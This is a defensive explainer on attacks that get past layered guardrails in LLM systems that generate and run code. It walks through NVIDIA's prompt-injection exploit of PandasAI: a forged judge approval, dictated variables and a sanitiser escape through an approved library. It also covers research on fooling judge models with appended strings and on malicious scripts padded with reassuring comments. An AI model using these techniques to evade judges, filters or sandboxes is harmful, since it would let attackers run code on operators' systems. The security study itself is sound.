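# Layered guardrail bypass in language-model systems that generate code

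## What happens between a user's request and the code that runs?

Many applications built on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, ask the model to write a program, a database query or a command, and then run it. Examples include assistants that answer questions about a spreadsheet, coding assistants and many of the more autonomous systems called agents. Outsiders can often get text into these applications, so developers add guardrails, which are checks that can block, alter or flag the model's inputs, its outputs or the actions that follow. A layered guardrail bypass is an attack that gets past several of these checks in turn and runs code of the attacker's choice on someone else's machine.

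### The path of one harmless request

Suppose a retail employee uploads a sales table with columns for date, region, amount and customer comments, and types "plot monthly sales from this table". The steps described below are a composite, and real products omit some or add others. They closely follow the analytics workflow in *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems*, by NVIDIA's AI red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses before outsiders do.

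The request goes first to a judge model, a language model used as a guardrail. It receives the employee's sentence and the operator's policy (for instance, that the assistant answers only questions about company data), and it returns a verdict, in this case "allow". The employee controls the whole sentence but not the policy. If the judge receives only these two inputs, the contents of the table have not been checked at this stage.

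Next, the application works out what to draw using a software development kit (SDK), a library that passes messages, structured data and tool calls between the model and the application. A tool call is a structured request, normally produced by the model, for the application to run a named function with given arguments. The employee's sentence becomes a small form, with "monthly totals of amount" in a field for the data and "line" in a field for the type of plot. The workflow that NVIDIA tested also had one field for data and one for plotting. The SDK can confirm that both fields exist and contain text, but this does not establish whether the text in the data field describes any data. Text in a named field looks like the application's own, but it still comes from the person who typed the request.

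At the code-generation step a model receives the two fields, the developer's instructions and the column names, perhaps with a few sample rows so that it can see how the dates are formatted. It returns a line of Python:

`df.groupby(df["date"].dt.to_period("M"))["amount"].sum().plot()`

This groups the rows by month, adds up the amounts and draws a line through the totals. The model can also refuse at this stage. Developers train models to decline some requests, and the same model that would have written the code then returns a refusal instead. By this point, the employee and whoever named the columns have both influenced the result. If the sample rows include the comments column, so have the customers whose comments appear in those rows.

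The code then goes to a static filter, a program that inspects code without running it and rejects whatever matches its rules. A typical rule forbids code that opens files or starts other programs. The filter returns the same code, an edited version of it, or an error. The developer wrote the rules, which are fixed and apply however the request is worded. But anyone who can influence the model can influence the code that the filter checks.

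Everything up to this point has been text. The Python interpreter is the execution point, the component that runs the code it is given. It takes in the code and the full table and produces a chart, along with any side effects the code has. Those side effects depend on the rights of the process the code runs in: which files it can open, which machines it can contact, and whether its settings contain passwords. A sandbox is a restricted environment that narrows those rights by limiting what running code can read, change or contact. How much it narrows them depends on the kind of sandbox.

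Finally, the system sends the chart back to the employee's browser. A plain image poses little risk, but an interactive chart is a small web page containing code, which the browser also has to run. Everyone who could influence the generated code could therefore influence what runs in the browser.

In three of these steps (giving the verdict, extracting fields and writing code), a language model reads text that the user supplied.

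### How a stranger's text gets into the program

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct if the attacker types the text into the application, and indirect if the text arrives in content that the model reads. In the sales example, a dishonest employee commits direct injection by typing such instructions into the request box. A customer commits indirect injection by leaving them as a comment, which reaches the model months later when an innocent employee uploads the table.

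The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation whose lists of common software risks many developers use as a reference, defines prompt injection more broadly. Its *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025* (OWASP, 2024) includes any input that changes a model's behaviour in unintended ways, even by accident. In one of its scenarios, a company hides an instruction in a job advertisement to detect applications written with AI, and an honest applicant triggers the detection by pasting the advertisement into a chatbot to polish a CV. OWASP also notes that a model can process text that a person can't see, so looking over a table before uploading it is weak protection.

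The difficulty is that the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of the table reach the model as a single sequence of text. Developers can mark off the parts and train the model to give some of them priority. This helps, but it does not guarantee that the model will treat text in a table cell only as data. OWASP says it is unclear whether any foolproof prevention exists. It adds that two common ways of making answers more accurate, retrieving documents for the model to consult and training it further on chosen examples, do not fully remove the weakness.

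An attacker who can put text in front of a model may be able to steer the code it writes, and no known method rules this out. Whoever runs the code therefore has to allow for the possibility that the attacker, in effect, wrote it. NVIDIA's red team likewise concludes that code from a model that follows untrusted input deserves the caution that developers already apply to input from users. This applies whenever the model's input contains any untrusted text, even one comment in one row. Nearly all requests for a sales chart will produce a sales chart, but the application has no dependable way of telling, from the model's side, which ones will not.

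The same reasoning applies to the earlier steps, because the judge's "allow" and the two extracted fields are also outputs of models that have read the user's words. An "allow" is some evidence that the request is harmless, but a user can try to word a harmful request so that the judge allows it.

Security engineers call a point where data passes from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one a trust boundary, and the system should check the data there. An upload form is an obvious example. The hand-off from the model to the interpreter is much less obvious, because the operator runs both and the code appears to come from inside the system. A developer may therefore run code that a stranger dictated to the company's own model, despite knowing never to run a program emailed by a stranger.

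When that goes wrong, the result is remote code execution, in which an outsider causes a machine to run code of the outsider's choice. The term is slightly awkward for a data-analysis assistant, since the product is meant to run code for its users. It applies here when the code goes beyond what the operator meant to offer. The employee is entitled to calculations on the uploaded table, but code that reads another user's files or the server's passwords is outside the offer, even if the employee asks for it. The distinction matters much less where a sandbox restricts all running code to the table and a chart, because arbitrary code can do little more there than permitted code can.

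### Two flaws that often occur together

OWASP's 2025 list has separate entries for prompt injection (LLM01), which concerns how text influences the model, and for what the application does with the model's output (LLM05). *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* defines the flaw as insufficient validation, sanitisation and handling of model output before it passes to other components. Its first example is output that goes straight into a system shell (the program that runs typed commands) or into a function that executes code.

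Each can occur without the other. A chatbot that only displays text may follow an injected instruction and write something absurd, but no other component acts on it. In the opposite case, which OWASP also describes, a user of a chat interface to a database asks for a query that deletes all the tables, the model writes it, and the application runs it. Nobody tricked the model, but the application failed to examine the query or check whether the user was allowed to delete anything before running it.

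The distinction matters because the two flaws need fixes in different places. OWASP's advice on LLM01 is to give the model a narrow role, mark external content as untrusted, filter inputs and outputs, restrict the model's privileges and require a person's approval for risky operations. The first three measures make a successful injection less likely, and the last two reduce the damage. Its main advice on LLM05 is to treat the model like any other user and validate what it sends to the systems behind it. OWASP adds that this flaw does more harm when the application gives the model greater privileges than its users have. In the sales example, that would happen if the interpreter could read every department's tables but the employee was allowed to see only one department's.

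OWASP (2025) has since added a separate *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, for systems that plan and act over several steps. Its entry ASI05, unexpected code execution, covers the outcome that the two older entries produce together. John Sotiropoulos, who co-leads that list, describes ASI05 in slides from January 2026 as unsafe code generation, shell execution or deserialisation triggered by crafted prompts or poisoned inputs. (Deserialisation means rebuilding a program's live objects from stored data, which in some formats can itself run code.) The example in Sotiropoulos (2026), *Agentic Security*, is Auto-GPT, an early autonomous agent. During a routine task, it opened a web page controlled by an attacker and followed instructions there to fetch and run a script. The script then escaped from the agent's badly configured container onto the host machine. The instructions on the page were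 an indirect prompt injection, and running the script without a check was a failure of output handling. *OWASP ASI05*, a glossary entry from the security vendor PointGuard AI, likewise treats the category as an extension of LLM01 and LLM05 to agents that chain several tools.

The numbers in these labels are ranks, which change between editions. Prompt injection is still first in the August 2026 edition, but improper output handling has dropped to tenth, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. The label "LLM05" therefore needs the year 2025 to identify improper output handling. Because the list covers all language-model applications, a low rank is weak evidence of how serious a risk is for an application built to run what the model writes.

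It is harder to establish how often any of this happens in practice. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not have made the 2026 list on recorded incidents alone, and that its first place reflects the judgement of practitioners. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to defend against injection, so few clear-cut cases reach public databases. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if such attacks were rare. Either way, the new edition advises developers to assume that someone will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to limit what the model may do and what its output can reach.

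A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number identifies an individual flaw rather than a kind of flaw. Each number refers to an entry in a public catalogue, so vendors, researchers and users can tell that they are discussing the same flaw. For example, CVE-2024-12366 identifies a flaw that let injected prompts run code through the data-analysis library PandasAI. A CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) score rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, using factors such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network, whether the attacker needs an account and how much damage can follow. It does not estimate how likely an attack is.

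### The attacker

From here on, we assume the attacker wants remote code execution at the execution point, which in the sales example means running their own program in the Python interpreter. Attackers usually want this to get other people's data, stored credentials or a foothold in the company's network. Getting the model to say something offensive or draw a misleading chart does not count as success.

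An attacker needs little access to start. Direct injection requires only an ordinary user's access, which on a public service may be a free account. Indirect injection requires no account, only a way to place text where the assistant will later read it, such as a comment field, a shared document or a web page. Unless the operator limits attempts, attackers can try repeatedly and adjust their wording based on the answers they get. They may also know much of the design, and if the application uses an open-source library, they can practise on their own copy.

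The attacker can act only through text that the application accepts. The attacker cannot log in to the server, change the operator's policy or the filter's rules, or intercept traffic between the components, and has not tampered with the model's training or the libraries that the application installs. Those attacks are also possible, and OWASP has separate entries for poisoned training data and compromised suppliers, but an attacker who has already succeeded at one of them doesn't need to get past the judge model.

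## How did one request pass every check in a data-analysis tool?

NVIDIA's AI red team found that a single typed request could run a terminal command on the machine behind one of the company's own analytics workflows. The workflow used PandasAI, an open-source Python library from SinaptikAI that has a language model turn a question about a table into Python code or an SQL database query, then runs the result. The red team reported the problem to the library's maintainers in June 2024, and it became CVE-2024-12366 on 11 February 2025. *PandasAI interactive prompt function can be exploited to run arbitrary Python code* (2025), a notice from CERT/CC, the US-sponsored centre that coordinated the disclosure, says that PandasAI implicitly trusted any code its agent generated.

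The request was one message with parts meant for different stages. NVIDIA lists five: text to get past a topic guardrail, text to fill two extracted variables, text to make the model write particular code, code to escape the library's restrictions, and a terminal command. In the published example, the command only creates an empty file to prove that it ran. Expert Insights' *NVIDIA Demonstrates AI Agent Exploits* reports that the team's prompts at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025 could open a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker types commands on the host machine.

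NVIDIA does not report how many attempts the request took or which model wrote the code. The case therefore shows that the route existed, but not how often it would have worked. The topic guardrail and the extraction step appear to have been part of NVIDIA's workflow, while the CVE concerns the PandasAI library, so no update to PandasAI would have fixed them.

### The topic guardrail

The guardrail used a prompt to have a model judge whether a request was on a permitted topic. It was meant to stop people from using a data assistant for anything else. The design relied on the wording of a request showing its purpose, and on any verdict in the text coming from that model.

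The red team's message read like an on-topic request for recent data, but it ended with lines imitating the guardrail's own approval. The judge received all of this as one text, so nothing reliably separated a real verdict from one written by the user.

To guard against imitated verdicts, the application can read the verdict from a separate output that only the judge writes, and reject any request containing text in the verdict's format. That would have stopped this message, though perhaps not a reworded one. The other assumption, that an on-topic request leads to safe code, is harder to fix. Such a request can still lead to hostile code, so even a correct verdict from this guardrail would not have shown whether the code was safe to run.

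### The two extracted variables

Next, a model filled in the data and plotting variables. This step probably wasn't meant as a security check, but it could have been the strongest one before the code ran.

The next stage used the data variable as a description of data. In its message, the red team dictated the variable's contents word for word, and those contents were a further instruction for the model that writes the code. The red team also asked for no plot.

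Restricting what the data variable may contain would have stopped the request here. If the variable may contain only table names, column names and operations from lists that the application already holds, ordinary program code can check it against those lists and reject everything else, without using a model. It would reject an instruction to produce a certain piece of code, however the attacker phrased it, because the instruction is not on the lists. The drawback is that honest users get an error when they want an analysis that the lists don't cover.

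### The code-generation step

The tool's protection consisted of the developer's instructions and the model's learned refusals. Both depend on the model noticing when text that describes its task is an attempt to take over the task. The text in the data variable presented the coding as finished and supplied the code to return, and the model returned that code.

The model could have refused, but programmers constantly give models code and ask for it back with or without changes, so this request probably looked routine. Better training might have caught this wording, but it would not guarantee catching the next one. The dependable places to stop the request were before the model, with a strict input field, or after it, by treating the generated code as untrusted. CERT/CC traces the vulnerability to the same difficulty, the lack of a clear separation between code and data in chatbots and agents.

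### The sanitiser

PandasAI checked the code with a sanitiser, a static filter with some added restrictions, to block dangerous operations. According to CERT/CC, the safeguards included limits on which modules the code could import, protections against jailbreaks (attempts to get around a system's restrictions) and lists of allowed items. NVIDIA's researchers got past all of these.

The central assumption was that code is safe if it imports only trusted libraries. But large libraries import other modules, and in Python those modules usually remain reachable through the library. The red team's code therefore used an approved library to reach a function that runs operating-system commands, without importing anything forbidden itself.

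NVIDIA also published a test that leaves out the language model. The researchers replaced it with a few lines of Python that return the same hostile code for any question, then asked an innocent question about sales by country, and the hostile code ran. This is a useful way to test a filter because it covers the worst case and doesn't depend on luck in getting a model to cooperate. The test also exposed another false assumption, that code cannot alter the restrictions placed on it. The running code could change the list of permitted items.

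A filter that approved individual functions instead of whole libraries would have blocked the simpler route. Blocking the other route requires keeping the rules where the generated code can't reach them, which in practice means outside the process that runs the code. The workflow had no such separation, and code that passed the sanitiser ran with the application's permissions.

### Trust passed from layer to layer

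The request passed because each layer relied on checks that the previous layer had not made. The guardrail's "allow" meant only that the request seemed to be about data, but the rest of the pipeline treated it as permission to proceed. The extraction step produced two named variables, and the code-generation step used them without checking that their contents matched their names. The interpreter then ran whatever the sanitiser let through.

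The sanitiser fits this description less neatly. Its developers clearly did not trust the model's code, since they wrote a filter for it, but they wrongly trusted the approved libraries and the filter's own list. The filter failed even though it was designed to check untrusted input, so telling developers to distrust every input, though sound advice, would not have been enough here.

In the red team's Black Hat talk, *From Prompts to Pwns*, Lynch and Harang (2025) describe the general pattern in three steps. Untrusted input enters a system, a component open to manipulation (such as a language model) parses or alters it, and the result goes to a tool that acts on it. Their rule for defenders, "Once tainted, always untrusted", covers both the extracted variables and the generated code. At each hand-off, a developer can ask who could have influenced the data and what the previous check established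 about it. In NVIDIA's workflow, the person typing the request could influence the data at every hand-off.

### Design failures and bugs

The guardrail and the code-generation step failed because both were designed to rely on a model to judge or resist text that an attacker had written. A patch can block one wording or trick, but it doesn't remove that reliance. The extraction step had a gap in validation, which a developer can close with ordinary code.

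The maintainers could fix each bug that let a request through the sanitiser, but the library's history suggests that the layer as a whole is not patchable. An outside researcher publicly reported an initial issue in April 2023, more than a year before NVIDIA made contact. OSV's *pandasai vulnerable to prompt injection* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source packages, records that version 0.8.1 fixed CVE-2023-39660, which let a crafted prompt run code. Another PandasAI flaw, CVE-2023-39661, allowed code execution through `_is_jailbreak`, one of the library's own safety functions. Safety's *PandasAI vulnerable to arbitrary code execution* (2023) advises users to upgrade to 0.8.2 or higher. A later flaw, CVE-2024-23752, affected versions through 1.5.17. According to OSV's *Code execution in pandasai* (2026), an attacker could describe the desired code in English inside a table,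 and a feature for producing synthetic data would generate and run it. The same entry notes that the vendor had already tried to restrict code execution after CVE-2023-39660.

The maintainers released another round of mitigations on 16 July 2024, less than three weeks after hearing from NVIDIA's team. According to release notes copied in Safety's *Pandasai*, version 2.2.9 added a security agent, and 2.2.10 blacklisted four names, including the modules `os` and `io`. Version 2.2.15 then stopped the keyword check from flagging harmless phrases such as "through osmosis", presumably because "osmosis" begins with "os". Version 2.4.0 was more careful, restricting libraries to specific functions, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of pandas-ai*.

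In November, PandasAI confirmed through CERT/CC that its mitigations addressed NVIDIA's original example. Five days later, NVIDIA sent an updated example showing remaining ways to bypass the mitigations.

The maintainers responded repeatedly, and NVIDIA thanks them for it. Besides changing the filters, they made two larger additions. The first is another model-based check, which PandasAI's *Advanced Security Agent* describes as a beta feature, possibly subject to a licence, that identifies whether a query could generate malicious code. NVIDIA believes attackers can bypass this check too, and it shares the main weakness of the topic guardrail. The second addition is a sandbox. ArslanSaleem (2025), in *feat(sandbox): adding docker sandbox*, proposed running the generated code in Docker, which isolates programs in containers. The project merged the change on 28 January 2025, two weeks before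 the CVE appeared.

### The library's present state

Published sources disagree about which PandasAI versions CVE-2024-12366 affects. CIRCL's *CVE-2024-12366* (2025), a copy of the official record kept by Luxembourg's incident response centre, lists only 2.4.0. OSV's *PandasAI interactive prompt function Remote Code Execution (RCE)* (2025) lists every release through 2.4.2, and CERT/CC writes "2.4.3 and earlier". None lists a version that fixes the flaw. An automated scanner that relied only on the official record could pass an installation that the other two sources list as vulnerable, so it would be prudent to treat the whole 2.x line as affected.

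CERT/CC's remedy depends partly on the user's settings. Users can choose standard, advanced or no security, and they can use the sandbox. CERT/CC advises against the no-security setting, which switches the protections off.

The record rates the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10. On the day of publication, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation, but judged that attackers could automate an attack and that success would give them total control. In June 2026, CIRCL showed a score of about 6% from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the chance that someone will exploit a flaw within 30 days. That was higher than the score for roughly nine in ten catalogued flaws.

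Version 3.0.0 followed on 7 October 2025, and a few months later Snyk, a security vendor that scans software packages, listed no known security issues in it. But CVE-2026-4998, a code-injection flaw published in March 2026, affects versions up to 3.0.0. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4998* (2026) says the vendor did not respond to the disclosure, and OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-4998* (2026) lists no fix or workaround from the vendor. GitLab's *CVE-2026-30273* (2026) describes a separate SQL injection flaw in 3.0.0, which lets an attacker insert commands into a database query.

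### Sanitising and isolating

NVIDIA concludes that filtering code is worth doing as an extra layer, but that isolating the code while it runs is the only reliable boundary. It rates the risk as high when generated code runs alongside the application, medium when it runs in a Docker container on the same machine, and low when it runs on a separate machine. These ratings are the team's judgement and are not based on measurements.

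The repeated failures in PandasAI show that a motivated team can keep finding ways around sanitising, but they all come from one codebase, so they aren't independent evidence. A second library, built by different developers, makes the argument stronger. HiddenLayer's *Safe_eval and safe_exec allows for arbitrary code execution* (2024) reports that an experimental package of LlamaIndex, a framework for building applications on language models, also let arbitrary code through despite a list of approved imports. The documentation for Vizro, a charting library with similar lists, warns that such safeguards "can never be 100% effective" and tells users to run Vizro in isolation.

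There is also reason to expect the pattern to continue, because Python gives running code many ways to reach other parts of its process, and large data libraries add more. A filter's author has to anticipate all of them, because an attacker needs only one. This argument is much weaker for a small query language with no access to files or other programs, and neither case involved a filter for such a language. The evidence therefore supports only the conclusion that filters are a poor main defence for general-purpose Python with large libraries.

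The claim about isolation rests more on reasoning, because NVIDIA did not publish a run of the same request against a sandboxed version of the workflow. The reasoning is good, since a sandbox can limit the damage even if nobody recognises the code as hostile. But the code would still have run, and it could still have read or falsified any data in the sandbox. How well a container protects also depends on its configuration.

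PandasAI's *Code Execution and Sandbox Environment* describes an optional sandbox, an offline container with restricted access to files, and strongly recommends it for public applications, untrusted input and production use. The sandbox protects an application only if the developer installs it as a separate package, has Docker running and enables it. Without those steps, the application still runs its generated code in the arrangement that NVIDIA grades as high risk.

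## How reliably can a judge model block a hostile request?

Reliability varies widely between judge models. In published tests, the same set of attack texts got past one judge almost every time and past another almost never. Reliability also depends on how much effort the attacker has made and how many legitimate requests the operator is willing to reject.

### From policy to verdict

A judge model receives the text under review and the operator's policy, written as a prompt. For the sales assistant, the policy might permit calculations and charts on the uploaded table and forbid anything involving other files, passwords or other machines. Depending on the verdict, ordinary program code then sends the request to the next stage or returns an error to the user.

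Underneath the one-word answer there is a number. A language model writes by giving every possible next word (strictly, every fragment of a word) a score, then choosing among the highest. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, describe the verdict of a yes-or-no judge as the gap between two of these scores:

`F = z_no − z_yes`

The judge answers "yes" or "no" depending on which scores higher, so a judge that was nearly undecided gives the same one-word answer as a judge that was certain. If "yes" means "allow", an attacker needs only enough influence over the text to raise the score for "yes" just above the score for "no". An operator who can see the scores can instead allow a request only when "yes" wins by a wide margin.

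Other guardrails are classifiers that directly give a text a harm score, which the application compares with a threshold. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these with judges that write an analysis before giving a verdict. Unlike a fixed list of harm categories, a written analysis can take into account the user's goal and the action the system is about to perform, but it takes longer to produce.

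Commercial filters often use coarse levels instead of fine scores. The October 2024 version of Microsoft's *Content filtering* describes a service that rates text as safe, low, medium or high for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The customer chooses the level at which blocking starts. None of those four categories would cover a polite request for code that reads a server's passwords. Microsoft's separate detectors for prompt attacks were optional and returned only a yes-or-no result. Operators who have "content filtering" switched on should therefore check which detectors it includes.

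### Choosing a threshold

Suppose a judge scores requests to the sales assistant from 0 (harmless) to 1 (hostile), and the application blocks every request that scores at or above a threshold. The table shows the results for seven invented requests at thresholds of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2.

| Request | Intent | Score | Block from 0.9 | Block from 0.5 | Block from 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plot monthly sales | legitimate | 0.03 | allowed | allowed | allowed |
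| Total sales by region, ignoring refunds | legitimate | 0.12 | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Attack worded as a question about recent data | hostile | 0.22 | missed | missed | blocked |
| Apply the employee's own formula to each row | legitimate | 0.41 | allowed | allowed | wrongly blocked |
| Attack worded as a request to fix some code | hostile | 0.55 | missed | blocked | blocked |
| List customer comments about stolen passwords | legitimate | 0.64 | allowed | wrongly blocked | wrongly blocked |
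| Open demand for the server's passwords | hostile | 0.93 | blocked | blocked | blocked |

The highest threshold blocks only one of the three attacks and none of the four legitimate requests. The lowest blocks all three attacks but also two of the legitimate requests. No threshold classifies all seven correctly, because one attack scores lower than two of the legitimate requests, so fixing the errors would require a judge that scores the requests differently.

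In a real application nearly all requests are legitimate, so false alarms are a bigger problem than the table suggests. If 10 of 10,000 daily requests are hostile, a judge that wrongly blocks just 1% of the rest will turn away about 100 legitimate requests a day, ten times the number of attacks. Employees will complain, and the operator will be tempted to raise the threshold for blocking. A judge that blocks everything detects every attack, so a detection rate published without a false-alarm rate is little evidence that a judge is usable.

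The rate of missed attacks depends on the operator and the attacker as well as the judge. The operator sets the threshold for blocking, and an attacker who can retry can then look for a wording that scores below it. The application should therefore tell a blocked user only that it blocked the request, because a visible score would show which rewordings help.

### Why judges miss attacks

A judge has to read the hostile text to assess it, so the attacker can address the judge directly, as NVIDIA's red team did by imitating an approval. The judge is also a language model, and it has no more reliable way to separate instructions from data than the model that writes the code.

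The judge may also share the main model's weaknesses. If an operator uses the same model for both jobs, wording that misleads the main model may well mislead the judge too. The two checks then fail on the same requests, so the judge adds much less protection than it appears to.

Many judge models are given too little of the conversation. In October 2024, Microsoft's detectors for harmful content and user prompt attacks checked the latest user message, and its detector for indirect attacks checked documents only where the developer had marked them as documents. An attacker can spread a hostile request over several messages that each look harmless. Even a single message can be impossible to judge on its own. "Use the export script that finance set up last month" is harmless if finance did set up the script but hostile if the attacker put it there, and the sentence doesn't show which. OpenAI's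 *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that classifiers that screen incoming text usually miss fully developed attacks, because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context.

A judge placed before the code-generation step is also limited to assessing the user's request, because the program doesn't exist yet. NVIDIA's on-topic request showed how little a request can reveal about the code that follows. Placing the judge after that step lets it read the program, but it still bases its verdict on text, including comments and names that don't affect what the program does.

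### The 99% bypass figure

Unit 42, the research lab of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that short, ordinary-looking pieces of formatting could turn a judge model's "block" into "allow". It built a fuzzer, a program that finds flaws by trying large numbers of unusual inputs, to test judge models. Infosecurity Magazine dates the lab's report, *Auditing the Gatekeepers*, to 10 March 2026.

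Unit 42 reports a 99% attack success rate across several widely used kinds of model, including open-weight models (which anyone can download) used inside companies, models specialised in scoring other models' output, and models with more than 70 billion parameters. It says retraining a judge on the inputs the fuzzer finds can reduce the rate to near zero. Unit 42 gives no results for individual models and no false-alarm rates.

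The paper by Li and colleagues describes the research behind the fuzzer in much more detail, and its results are less alarming for anyone running a safety judge. In its experiments, judge models compared answers, mostly to mathematics problems, with a reference answer, and an attack succeeded if the judge accepted a wrong answer. The paper explicitly excludes attempts to get harmful content past a safety filter. It mainly addresses the risk that a model in training might happen to find answers that fool the judge grading it.

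The main test also favored the attack. The researchers replaced the entire wrong answer with a short string, and counted a success if the judge accepted any string in a pool. For one judge and problem set, the pool held 936 strings. Measured this way, the success rate exceeded 90% in 22 of 24 combinations of six general-purpose judges and four problem sets. The median success rate for a single string was about 30%.

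The attack's success rate fell sharply when the researchers kept the wrong answer and added a string to the end. This test is closer to what an attacker would do, since a hostile request has to keep its hostile content. The rate was 58.1% on the specialised judge Omni-Judge, 27.5% on a small Llama model, at most 23% on the Qwen and Gemma judges, and zero on two other specialised judges.

Safety judges may well share the weakness, because many of them also assess a text by choosing between two words. But an operator can't treat 99% as the chance that a hostile request will pass a safety judge. Unit 42 may have tested such judges separately, but its report gives no breakdown that would show this.

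An attacker would also need the scores behind the model's next word. Unit 42 describes its tool as interacting with a model strictly as a user would, but the tool's search relies on those scores, and an application that returns only a verdict doesn't reveal them. An attacker can get them by running an open-weight judge on a private machine, so an operator who uses a popular open-weight judge unchanged is more exposed than one whose judge nobody else can run.

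How well retraining protected a judge against unfamiliar strings varied with the judge and the method. On Omni-Judge, the success rate of strings from the collection used in retraining fell from 99% to almost zero. But unfamiliar strings, found by searching other families of models, still succeeded about 32% of the time after the first retraining method, which was no improvement. A second method, which sorted the training strings into nine types and gave each type equal weight, lowered that rate to 10%. On two Qwen-based judges, unfamiliar strings succeeded less than 1% of the time after either method. For one of these judges, the rate had been 98% before retraining.

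Retraining can also make a judge more vulnerable. In one experiment, researchers retrained Omni-Judge on 50 strings, most of them from two of the nine types. Unfamiliar strings then succeeded 99.9% of the time, up from 30% before retraining. The judge had apparently learned to recognise the training examples but become somewhat less strict in general. Familiar strings succeeded less than 1% of the time, so an operator who tested only those would have concluded that the retraining had worked.

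Li and colleagues repeated the search against two of the repaired judges, using each judge's own predictions, and found nothing that worked. However, 3,954 new strings found on other models still had a success rate of about 12% on Omni-Judge. The repaired judges continued to accept more than 99.9% of the correct answers in the test, so they hadn't become safer merely by rejecting more. These results are good for the tested attack, but they don't show how the judges would handle a patient attacker who invents a new approach.

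### Malicious scripts with reassuring comments

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, tested judges on a task closer to the one in this report. Its customers can upload small programs called Workers, and Cloudflare uses language models to help detect abusive ones. In March 2026, its threat researchers found a script with thousands of lines of comments telling AI reviewers that the code was legitimate. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026), published on 29 April, describes the experiment that followed.

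The researchers took 100 scripts that Cloudflare had confirmed as malicious or abusive. About half were phishing pages and about a third were proxies or tunnels for hiding traffic. They made 23 versions of each script, adding between 1 and 1,000 reassuring comments at random places, some in other languages. Seven unnamed models, four of them fast and cheaper and three of them flagships, then judged whether the scripts were malicious. Cloudflare reports 18,400 calls, but running 23 versions of 100 scripts through seven models would take 16,100, and it doesn't explain the difference.

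The comments affected different models in opposite ways. With 20 comments per script, one of the cheaper models' detection rate fell from 90% to 67%. Another's rose from 65% to 75%, and reached 91% with 1,000 comments, apparently because the model treated so much reassurance as a warning sign. The three flagship models' rates stayed level or rose slightly. The same trick can therefore lower one judge's detection rate and raise another's, and an operator can't tell which will happen without testing the judge in use.

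File size had a much larger effect than the comments.

| Size of script | Number of scripts | Detected, no comments added | Detected, 20 comments added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 99.0% |
| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 63.6% |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 12.3% |

Cloudflare gives two reasons for the collapse. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and a few malicious lines are hard to find among thousands of harmless ones, such as those of a standard library packed into the same file. The results in the table don't distinguish between these causes. The model with the largest input limit could take 2.8 MB, so no model received the full text of any script over 3 MB, and the missing part may have contained the malicious lines. The groups between 500 KB and 3 MB are a fairer test of whether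 a model overlooks code it has received. They also show a fall, but they contain only 13 scripts.

File size probably also explains much of the drop in detection, to 53%, that Cloudflare reports for files where comments made up less than 1% of the content. Cloudflare warns that this is a "bypass zone" for subtle reassurance. But 20 comments are under 1% of a large file and a much bigger share of a small one, so large files, which the models were already missing, must make up much of that group. If we weight the rows of the table by the number of scripts, average detection is about 67% both with no comments and with 20. A few comments in a large file may still have some effect, and the last row suggests a modest one.

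The translated versions give the clearest evidence that the models were responding to wording. One model flagged 68% of the scripts with 1,000 English comments and 82% with 1,000 Russian comments, although the code did the same thing in both cases.

Every script in the study was malicious, so the study could not measure how often a judge flags harmless code. The model that reached 91% might have flagged heavily commented scripts from honest programmers just as often. Customers also wrote these scripts in advance, whereas a model writes the sales assistant's code moments before it runs. That code is usually short, which should help the judge, unless an attacker can make it long.

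### The case for an imperfect judge

OpenAI acknowledges in *Safety in building agents*, a guide for developers, that its built-in guardrails "alone are not foolproof" and calls them "an effective first wave of protection". The guide gives no detection rate to support "effective", but the reasoning is sound. A judge can stop careless attacks and ones copied from the internet. It makes a more skilled attacker try repeatedly, and an operator can notice and act on repeated blocked requests from one account. It also catches ordinary misuse that involves no attack, such as an employee asking the sales assistant for legal advice.

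Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes this case more formally, alongside a proof that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt will defeat it. According to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026), he argues that defenders should aim to make finding that prompt take more resources than attackers have. They would do this by constantly looking for new attacks, updating the guardrails after each one, and preparing to limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

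A judge model may deter a casual user, who may give up after three refusals. But if the interpreter can reach every department's sales records and the server's credentials, an attacker may be willing to spend weeks searching for a request that gets through. The judge's value therefore depends partly on how well the later layers limit what an attacker can gain.

### What a judge needs

The operator should keep the policy separate from the text under review. OpenAI advises developers never to put untrusted text in developer messages, which models prioritise, and to pass it in user messages. For a judge, this means putting the policy in the developer message and the employee's request in the user message. The application should also remove text that imitates the markers between messages. When Li and colleagues filtered out strings containing such markers, verdict words and similar signals, the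 success rate of unfamiliar strings on Omni-Judge fell from 30.4% to 1.4%. On one of the Qwen judges it fell only from 98.3% to 94.5%, because plain words also worked. Cleaning the input takes little effort and is worth doing, but it isn't a sufficient defence on its own.

NVIDIA's case showed why the application should read the verdict from a separate output. That output should have a field that can hold only "allow" or "block", and the application should treat anything except an exact "allow" as a block. This fixed format does less to improve the quality of the verdict itself. Li and colleagues fooled judges that already answered with a single word, although they did not test judges whose software enforced a fixed format.

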